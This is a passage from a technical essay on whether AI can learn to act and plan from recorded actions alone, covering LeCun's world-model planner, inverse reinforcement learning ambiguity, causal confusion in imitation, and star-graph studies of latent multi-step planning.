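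MIRI had a successful partial run by January 2022. In March 2023 it replaced the remaining large prizes with a rate of $10 a step, and in October it stopped recruiting writers. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI wrote in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had hoped to build a new type of dataset and to find someone who could run an organisation to produce it, but had done neither. Machine learning had also advanced, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might not be useful more than two years later. The closure is evidence that written thoughts are hard to collect, but it doesn't test the hypothesis, because the planned experiment apparently never took place.

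About three years after the announcement, a reader commented that language models with visible thoughts had since arrived, citing DeepSeek, QwQ and OpenAI's o1-preview, which partly hid its thoughts from users. The reader did not think these models came from training on synthetic texts annotated with thoughts. If the reader is right, a model can learn to write useful thoughts without 30 million words of purpose-made examples. But that does not show that actions alone are enough, because these models were pretrained on ordinary text and their developers then relied heavily on rewards for correct answers.

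### LeCun's world model and planner

LeCun would not expect a larger collection of written thoughts to solve the problem. In a 2024 interview with Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he said that language is "not the only substrate of thought". In his 2022 paper, he argues that much common-sense knowledge does not appear in any text because people acquire it from the physical world.

LeCun's proposed system separates jobs that a cloned policy has to do all at once. A world model predicts what an action would lead to, a cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor searches for actions with a low total cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes three more modules. One perceives the current state, one serves as short-term memory, and a "configurator" sets up the others for the current task.

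The system can act in two ways. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a policy turns the current state directly into an action, as a cloned policy does. In Mode-2, the system plans:

1. The perception module estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one at a time, using sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T).
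5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce F, and the system repeats steps 3 to 5 until the cost is low.
6. The system carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. In the classical version, they write the world model and the cost function by hand, but LeCun's system would learn the world model and part of the cost function.

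Suppose an invoice looks like a duplicate. The world model predicts that paying it will cost nothing today but 10 next week, when someone has to recover the money, and that querying it will cost 1 today and nothing next week. The planner therefore queries the invoice. Suppose the supplier then starts to refund duplicates automatically. Once the world model has learned this, the predicted cost of paying falls to 0.5, and the planner pays. A policy cloned from the bookkeeper's old recordings would keep querying such invoices.

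A planner of this kind can learn from the same recordings as a cloned policy, because the recordings also show the state that followed each action, which a world model learns to predict. But competent people make few bad choices, so their recordings contain little about the consequences of such choices. This matters because, as LeCun stresses, a world model's quality depends on the diversity of the sequences it observes. The recordings also lack the costs, which designers have to write or the system has to infer from the expert's behaviour.

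Predicting the future in full detail is usually impossible. In Meta AI's example, a driver needs to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts a compressed representation of what comes next. If x is a video clip and y is the clip that follows, encoders turn them into lists of numbers, s_x and s_y, and a predictor learns to produce s_y from s_x. If training only minimised prediction error, the encoders could output the same numbers for every video, which would make every prediction correct. JEPA training prevents this "collapse" by also requiring the representations to carry information about the video.

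LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs to plan at different levels of detail. At the top level, the system might predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch the ingredients, mix them and fry the batter. Each step then becomes a subgoal for the level below, down to the cook's hand movements.

The paper leaves some problems open. The actor can improve a plan most efficiently when small changes in an action change the cost smoothly. Clicks and keystrokes don't allow this, so for such actions LeCun falls back on search methods like those in game-playing programs. The configurator, which would have to find the subgoals in a complex task, may be the most important part of the design for long office tasks, but LeCun considers it the least understood.

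### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since built and tested parts of the design. V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from internet-scale video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. *VJEPA* (2026), a separate work despite its name, reports that this kind of training has enabled robots to handle objects by planning, without task-specific training. V-JEPA 2 used a similar mix of data to Video PreTraining, but produced a world model for a planner to use rather than a policy.

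*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of earlier planning work "promising yet still limited". The planner in that work searches for actions that bring the predicted representation close to a goal's representation within a set number of steps. Somebody has to provide the goal, and the planner cannot account for consequences beyond the last step. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, is about stably training a whole JEPA directly from pixels. By September 2026, *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a work on autonomous driving, could cite new studies of hierarchical planning and of updating the world model while planning.

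LeCun left Meta to pursue world models at his own company, AMI Labs. He had run Meta's AI research for 12 years, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. In late May, LeCun's research circle released a formal proof about JEPA and a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle.

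LeCun wrote in 2022 that giving a language model a new goal on the fly was essentially impossible. People now do this in a sentence, for example when they ask GPT-6 Astra to carry out a task on a computer. This is evidence against the claim that planning requires an architecture like LeCun's. It is much weaker evidence against the need to supply reasons in the data or the training signal, since such agents typically write out their reasoning before they act.

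### Whether supplied structure sets a ceiling

Supporters of scale can reply that supplied structure limits a system to what its designers understood, which is Sutton's bitter lesson applied to reasoning. MIRI's format looks vulnerable to this objection because authors must sort their thoughts into a few categories and write them in English. A good dungeon master may rely on a sense of pace that is hard to put into words, and a model might find a better way to construct stories that fits none of the categories. Training would discourage the model from using it, because the thought-mode loss is lowest when the model reproduces the authors' distribution of thoughts, including the poor ones.

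But the same is true of bare actions. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of actions, including their mistakes. Leaving out the reasons therefore does not remove the ceiling, because it comes from imitation. It does leave the model free to arrive at the same actions in a different way, which is valuable if the human way suits a neural network badly.

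The reply has less force against LeCun, who shares the worry behind it. He expects built-in assumptions to be brittle, and he prefers objectives to programmed behaviours partly because they require fewer such assumptions. His system would learn its world model from data and could use extra computation to consider more plans, which fits Sutton's view that search scales. Designers would still fix the division into modules and the built-in part of the cost function. LeCun says learning must never change that part, so that the system does not drift towards bad behaviour. If designers get it wrong, a better planner will only pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

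## Do actions determine the reasons behind them?

A planner like LeCun's needs an objective, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an expert's behaviour. The method looks for a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, under which that behaviour makes sense in a known environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified its central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a perfect learning algorithm with unlimited recordings would face this difficulty, because the behaviour doesn't contain enough information to determine which reward function is the right one.

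### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer knows how the environment works and what an expert does in every state, and assumes that the expert acts optimally. A reward function R then fits if, in every state, the expert's action is worth at least as much in the long run as any alternative. Ng and Russell's condition, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, is

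(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π contains the same probabilities under the expert's policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the expert's policy from then on, so the condition compares the expected value of the next state under the expert's action with that under action a.

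The reward R = 0 always satisfies this condition, because if the expert wants nothing, every action is equally good, including the recorded ones. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out this reward. They also describe an ambiguity of units, which is harmless because rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ambiguity matters when rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment would produce different behaviour in another.

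Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large the ambiguity is for an agent that favours better actions but chooses with some randomness. Let λ be the amount of randomness and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Then every reward function of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

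produces the observed policy π, whatever numbers one picks for v. In an environment with 1,000 states, that leaves 1,000 numbers free. The number v(s) is the value to the agent of being in state s, future included, and the policy does not reveal it. An observer therefore cannot tell how much of an action's appeal lies in its immediate result and how much in what follows. The bookkeeper may colour a row because a marked-up sheet is satisfying in itself, or because a query at the end of the month will recover some money.

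A change of circumstances can help distinguish these explanations. If the firm abolished the month-end queries and the bookkeeper then stopped colouring rows, satisfaction with the sheet would be a poor explanation for the colouring. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to an added constant. Amin and Singh showed that a learner who can design the environments needs only a small number of them. But both results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Amin and Singh assume that the agent chooses optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known.

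### Goals and mistakes

A choice between two options shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a person chooses the first option with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b·d))

where d is how much more the person values the first option than the second, and b is how reliably the person acts on that difference (1/λ in the notation above). With b = 1 and d = 2, the probability is 0.88. With b = 2 and d = 1, it is also 0.88. The choices fix only the product b·d, so they cannot distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weak one. Even b = −1 and d = −2 gives 0.88, and that person prefers the second option but tends to choose what they like less.

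Changing the options might help, although repeating the same choice does not. Suppose someone offers the person a bonus worth 1 for choosing the second option. The bonus lowers d by 1.

| b | d before the bonus | Chooses first option, before | Chooses first option, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The three explanations now make different predictions. But the test works only if the bonus is worth 1 to this person, in the same units as d, and b stays the same when money is involved. These are assumptions about the person's mind, and we cannot confirm them from the choices alone.

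Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because one can define a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

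The usual response to such puzzles is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and found that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. The absurd pairs for the bookkeeper are as follows.

- The bookkeeper wants nothing and colours these rows regardless.
- The bookkeeper wants to colour exactly these rows, for no further reason, and does so.
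- The bookkeeper wants to avoid colouring exactly these rows, and always takes the worst available action.

A program for any of these pairs of goal and planner needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the policy itself. No other pair that fits can have a much shorter program, because it must also contain enough information to generate the policy. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to a program's length. For example, if one account is that the bookkeeper wants to catch overpayments and is fairly good at it, an almost equally simple account is that the bookkeeper wants to let overpayments through and systematically acts against that wish.

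Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person must be longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify many biases in detail. Program length also depends on the programming language, so they have to restrict the result to languages they consider reasonable. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, since a preference for simplicity would still hardly distinguish a goal from its opposite.

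Much of this does not matter for a cloned policy, because all the pairs that fit produce the same actions. A system that only has to reproduce those actions need not choose between the pairs. A system meant to do better than the expert must choose, because it has to decide which of the expert's actions were mistakes. A system must also choose, at least implicitly, in situations the recordings do not cover. Real recordings never contain the whole policy, and how a learner fills the gaps depends on the purpose it infers for the actions.

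### What the demonstrator responded to

Besides misjudging an expert's goals, a learner can misidentify which features of a situation the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and fails on the road. An identical network whose images leave out the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

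Training favours the light because it predicts almost every braking frame. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the light comes on one frame after the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" correctly predicts 29 of the 30 braking frames. It misses only the first, when the driver reacted to the pedestrian. A policy that follows only this rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

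Testing the policy on recordings held back from training does not expose the mistake, because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared policies with and without information about the car's past path. The policy with this information predicted the held-back data better, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues also displayed the previous action as a number on the screen in the video game Pong. This lowered the policy's error on held-back demonstrations, but it also lowered the policy's score when it played.

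If a state has n features, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or about a million for twenty features. The true causes are the features that would change the expert's action if someone altered them independently of everything else. The dashboard light is not a cause of braking, because switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake.

Researchers have not solved this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and says that each of these failures has so far needed its own fix or repeated questions to the expert. It also notes a dispute over whether the failures come from causal confusion or from the distributional shift that a policy's own actions cause. Either way, the long memory that lets FDM-1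 connect an email to an action an hour later has a drawback, because it also contains more of the user's previous actions for the policy to copy.

### What the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the expert acts on information that the recording does not contain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. A model trained on the choices and results, but not the tip, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. This is correct for the expert, but when the model acts in the expert's place, it opens a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is 50%.

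The model mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew the location. Statisticians mark this difference by writing do(a) for an action that somebody imposes from outside. In this example, P(prize | a) = 1 but P(prize | do(a)) = 0.5, and the second probability is the correct one for an imitator's own choice.

The error can persist even when results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues also considered a gambling machine with five arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator that does not know the best arm pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the evidence for arm 3 over arm 1 is

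(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2

so losing on arm 3 doubles the odds that arm 3 is the better of the two. If the imitator counts only the result, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and the loss counts against arm 3, as it should. In one sample run, an imitator that made this mistake pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. Imitators that ignored their own pulls as evidence mostly settled on the best arm.

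After a supplier admits a double charge on the phone, a bookkeeper might colour a row yellow and then email the manager about the refund. A policy cloned from the bookkeeper's actions would colour some rows yellow without any such call. In its training data, the most likely action after colouring a row is to send an email about a refund, so the policy would probably email the manager about a refund that nobody has promised.

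Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". In their remedy, an expert who knows the hidden fact watches the learner and says, at each step, what the expert would have done. Recordings cannot provide this, because once the learner departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events would not be enough, since the hidden fact influenced how often each sequence occurred. They describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what is hidden.

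The problem is smaller when the observations include most of what the expert knew. This is probably true of much office work, because the relevant email or document appears on the screen at some point. A longer memory helps in those cases, but not when the expert learned something in a phone call that the observations don't include.

### What a capable agent has to encode

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind seem to support the opposite conclusion. They show that an agent that succeeds widely enough must have learned how its environment works, however it was trained. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves this for agents that cope with changes to the environment, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves it for agents that can pursue many different goals.

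| | Changing environments (2024) | Changing goals (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One decision, which does not affect the environment | Many decisions in a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other |
| What the observer knows | The agent's utility function (how it scores outcomes) and each change to the environment | Each goal that the agent receives |
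| Required competence | Near-best results after any change to individual variables, or any random mixture of such changes | A limited failure rate on goals with up to n successive subgoals |
| What the behaviour reveals | Causes and probabilities of everything that affects the utility, in almost all environments | The probability that each action leads to each state |

The proof for changing environments uses the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose that paying a wrong invoice costs 10 and querying an invoice costs 1. A competent agent queries when the chance of an error exceeds 10%. The agent is then told that, with probability q, someone has swapped the invoice for a wrong one. If p is the usual error rate, the chance of an error is now q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts to query at q = 0.05, then 0.05 + 0.95p = 0.1, so we can infer from its decisions that p is about 5%.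 Richens and Everitt showed that enough tests of this kind recover the whole causal structure, including variables that the agent cannot see. When the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The theorem about changing goals uses either-or goals. The agent may satisfy either of two conditions, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. If P is the true probability of a transition and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

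√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11 and about 0.07 when n = 101. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode any transition probabilities. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The proof does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 follow-up, addresses that case.

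These theorems are compatible with the ambiguity of goals because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues explain that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can help determine the third. Planning derives a policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the environment and the policy, and the theorem derives the environment from the policy and the goal. Someone who is wrong about the agent's goal will therefore also be wrong about its model of the world. In the invoice example, if paying a wrong invoice cost the agent 5 instead of 10, the agent would query above a 20% chance of error, and the same switch at q = 0.05 would imply an error rate of about 16%.

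Acting competently can require a world model without revealing the motive behind the action. For example, a chess program that tries to lose as quickly as possible needs the same knowledge of the rules as one that tries to win.

The theorems give the scale-only view less support than the papers' titles suggest. They describe agents that already succeed and do not show that cloning produces such agents. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The agents in the 2025 experiment learned from random actions, which reveal far more about the consequences of bad choices than recordings of experts do. Neither theorem shows that the agent plans. An observer could work out the world model from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may not use anything like it when it acts.

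### Variety, interventions and knowledge of people

Supporters of scale can reply that real data are varied enough to separate rival explanations. Large invoices from familiar suppliers would do this for the bookkeeper, and recordings from some cars with a broken brake light would correct the network that follows the light. More data helps less if it lacks such cases. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of trajectories. The learned reward functions relied on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons.

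Interventions are more efficient because they create the missing cases on purpose. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert under every possible set of causes. They then tested these candidate sets by asking the expert what to do in states where the candidates disagreed, or by running the network under different candidates and comparing the total rewards. In two simple control tasks, running the network identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked in those tasks, but not in the video games. The method also requires the features of the state to be separated in advance, which is hard for a screen image.

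Other researchers have found easier ways to get the same information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies only the starting state and needs neither an expert nor a reward, though it was tested on two small simulated systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the demonstrator was looking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recorded data, but this works only because its designers already knew that the previous action was the misleading feature to remove. Each of these methods adds something to the actions, but none adds written reasons. For office work, asking a bookkeeper to process a few dozen altered invoices might reveal more about what the bookkeeper responds to than thousands of ordinary recordings would.

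The most promising reply to Armstrong and Mindermann appeals to knowledge of people. They observe that people constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour alone. A language model could learn many of these assumptions from text. It would then give little weight to the idea that a bookkeeper wants overpayments to go through and always acts against that wish.

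Anyone who gives this reply concedes part of the structured view, because the assumptions come from what people have written about reasons rather than from the recorded actions. The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Researchers can instead build a model of human choice by hand or fit one to data, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

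General knowledge of people also helps a model rule out absurd explanations more than it helps the model choose between ordinary ones. A bookkeeper might sensibly check large invoices or new suppliers, and even a model trained on every accounting manual would need evidence about this bookkeeper to know which of the two reasons led to a particular yellow row.

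## Can training on answers alone discover a multi-step plan?

Even when recordings contain enough information to single out the right explanation, training may not find it. A network learns by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A plan with several steps may lower the loss only once every step is right, in which case getting some of the steps right gives gradient descent no direction toward the full plan. Researchers study this problem with puzzles that have a single correct answer, so that the only difficulty is finding the method.

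### A star graph worked by hand

The usual puzzle is a star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from one central node. This one has its centre at S and three branches:

S – B – M – R

S – F – C – Q

S – J – A – K

The model does not receive this picture. It receives the nine connections, or edges, in random order, together with a start and a target:

M–R, S–F, A–K, B–M, S–J, C–Q, S–B, F–C, J–A; start S, target Q

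The task is to name the first node on the path from S to Q. The edges at S narrow the answer to F, J or B but give no way to choose among them. The branches are the same length, and the labels change from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising them doesn't help.

The efficient method is to trace back from the target, Q. Q appears in only one edge, C–Q. The other edge at C is F–C, and the other edge at F is S–F, so the answer is F. With R as the target, the same edges would give B. Working forwards from S also works but requires following all three branches to see which one reaches Q.

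The puzzle's edges and target correspond to the state in action-only data, F to the expert's action, and the backward trace to the missing rationale. A model that has to output F immediately must do the tracing inside the network, so the puzzle tests latent planning. Its depth is three because Q is three edges from S.

### Why copying the whole path fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained models to write the whole path, which here would be S, F, C, Q. During training, the model predicts C with the correct F already in its input. This is called teacher forcing, and behavioural cloning does the same whenever the state includes the expert's earlier actions.

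Only the first node of the path requires planning, because teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one. Once F is given, the model can find the edge that leads outwards from F and copy the node at the other end. A model that guesses the first node and copies the rest has a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10 on F and almost zero on C and Q. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

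The models learned the cheat instead of learning to plan. After training on 200,000 puzzles of a single shape, each model chose the right branch on new puzzles of that shape about as often as random guessing would. This happened with transformers (the usual design for language models), including a pretrained one, and with Mamba, a different kind of network. When the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

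Two changes to the training helped. When the models wrote the path backwards from the target, every step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the correct earlier nodes during training removed the cheat. Most models then failed to fit even the training puzzles, but on some easier graphs, models learned to solve new puzzles.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also explain why the first node is so hard to learn by itself. Suppose the network could perform any of 10 operations at each of five steps, and only one sequence traces the path correctly. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and one with four correct operations out of five does no better than a guess. With feedback on each step, the network could find the correct sequence in at most 50 tries, 10 for each step.

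Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that models can learn the task with ordinary next-token training after small changes to it, such as mixing branches of different lengths or sometimes choosing a target partway along a branch. These changes left the cheat available but added easier problems whose solutions are part of the solutions to the harder ones. For example, tracing back from C to S covers most of the steps needed to trace back from Q.

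Extra output helped only when it showed the missing steps. In one experiment, the models first had to list the two ends of every branch in pairs, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies more in reconstructing a branch than in choosing between branches. None of the successful changes worked well on larger graphs, and Frydenlund warns against treating such puzzles as a stand-in for search in natural data.

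### Mixing shallow and deep problems

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had more success with a wider variety of graphs. They measured each puzzle by its lookahead, the number of steps a model has to search from the start to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. They trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples to predict only the next node.

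The results depended on the mixture of training examples. Graphs generated at random mostly had a lookahead of one or two, and larger lookaheads were exponentially rarer. A model trained on these graphs did badly on deep puzzles, even at depths that had occasionally appeared in its training data. A model trained on a balanced mixture, with every lookahead equally common, became almost perfect. The later *Depth Ceiling* study, described below, summarises this as near-perfect planning over at least 15 steps. When the training examples only went up to a lookahead of 12, the model also managed 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

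Saparov and colleagues intervened on the network's internal connections to find how it solved the puzzles. For each node, the network keeps a record of which other nodes it can reach. Each layer can join two records, so if F's record includes C and C's includes Q, F's new record includes Q. The distance a record covers can therefore double at every layer, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which a transformer's lookahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. A transformer with k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The network's width must grow with the number of nodes, and every position must be able to read every other. The construction shows that a lack of layers does not by itself explain a failure at four or five steps.

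Even with the balanced mixture, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models learned no more reliably than smaller ones. Letting the models write out their search one node at a time reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

### The Depth Ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked what happens without the easier problems. In their star graphs, the model outputs only the first node, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat. They trained each model on puzzles of a single depth and a single number of branches, starting at depth three because at depth two the answer is the node next to the target. If a model succeeded, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on puzzles one step deeper, so nothing learned on shallow puzzles could help with deep ones.

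Random guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. To make the results comparable, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. With k branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Xu and colleagues tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if its skill was significantly above chance for at least one of these branch counts, at a significance threshold of 1 in 100,000.

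| Model | Training puzzles per setting | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, not fine-tuned | 3 worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, but it found plans only two steps longer. Adding layers, width or attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) did not get the small transformer to depth four. Model size helped much more with breadth. The small transformer failed on puzzles with ten branches even at depth three, while every fine-tuned language model solved them.

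The models first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which brought them up to chance. Then they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance on new puzzles. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it went on to memorise its training graphs. One would expect an abrupt jump if a partly correct method brings almost no improvement.

OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues instead turned off its written reasoning and gave it three solved puzzles in the prompt. They treat its result of seven steps as a lower bound on what training could achieve, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting in the models they could train. GPT-5.4 can carry out seven steps in its activations, but its pretraining may have included path-finding problems of many depths, so it may not have discovered the method from answers at one depth. The study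 does not cover GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

The most surprising result was that models fine-tuned on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of six, seven and eight steps, even though models trained directly on puzzles of those depths never got above chance. Xu and colleagues put the limit of this generalisation at eight steps, but in one passage they describe GPT-4o as above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine steps.

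This is why they separate discovering a strategy from executing it. The model could carry out six steps after training on five-step puzzles, so training on six-step puzzles must have failed because they gave it no way to find the method.

Execution also has a limit. At depths beyond those they were trained on, some models scored worse than chance because they picked the right branch but named the wrong node on it. In the example above, such a model would answer C instead of F, as if it had stopped tracing one step too early. This mistake accounted for 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors.

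A control experiment showed that the puzzles are easier when the models write down the steps. Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the backward trace (Q, C, F in the example) before the answer. After about 20 training updates, the Qwen models solved 20-step puzzles, the deepest attempted. The small transformer also solved most of the 20-step puzzles, but it needed much longer training and failed on puzzles with ten branches.

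They then removed the written steps one at a time, so that the small transformer had to do each missing step internally. With two branches, it learned to plan six steps ahead without writing anything, twice as far as it had learned to plan from answers alone. It failed at seven steps, and with more branches it failed from four steps onward. So for this network, the main obstacle to planning four to six steps ahead with two branches was discovering how to do it. With more branches, the network's capacity also seems to have been a problem.

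It is less clear how firm the ceilings are. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 puzzles per setting because of the cost, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit. The results at depth five are also uneven. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters solved graphs with four and five branches but not those with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only on those with four. There is no obvious reason why four branches should be harder than ten, so luck probably affects whether a model learns the method in a given training run. Repeated runs might show a gradual decline in the probability of success rather than a sharp ceiling.

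Star graphs also lack the local clues that real tasks often contain. A menu label that resembles the goal, for example, can help a model before it has the whole plan. For this reason, Xu and colleagues regard star graphs as the cleanest test, but a model that fails on them may still succeed on tasks with such clues.

### Why intermediate steps make learning easier

Parity is the standard theoretical example of this problem. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether a fixed but unknown half of the positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 positions that matter.

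A small number of examples is enough to determine the right choice. A wrong choice agrees with the correct answer on half of all random inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is about 0.05%. Solving a set of linear equations would then find the right positions.

Finding the right positions is much harder for gradient descent. A choice with 15 of the 16 positions right still matches the answer exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss, so the loss doesn't show that it is close. The data are enough to identify the right positions, but the loss gives almost no indication of how to reach them.

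*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) added intermediate answers. Each of the first ones gives the parity of two relevant bits, each of the next combines two of those results, and so on up to the final answer. With 16 relevant bits, that makes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labels, including the final answer. To learn one of the first eight, a network has to find the right pair of bits among only 496 possible pairs. Every later label depends on just two earlier ones.

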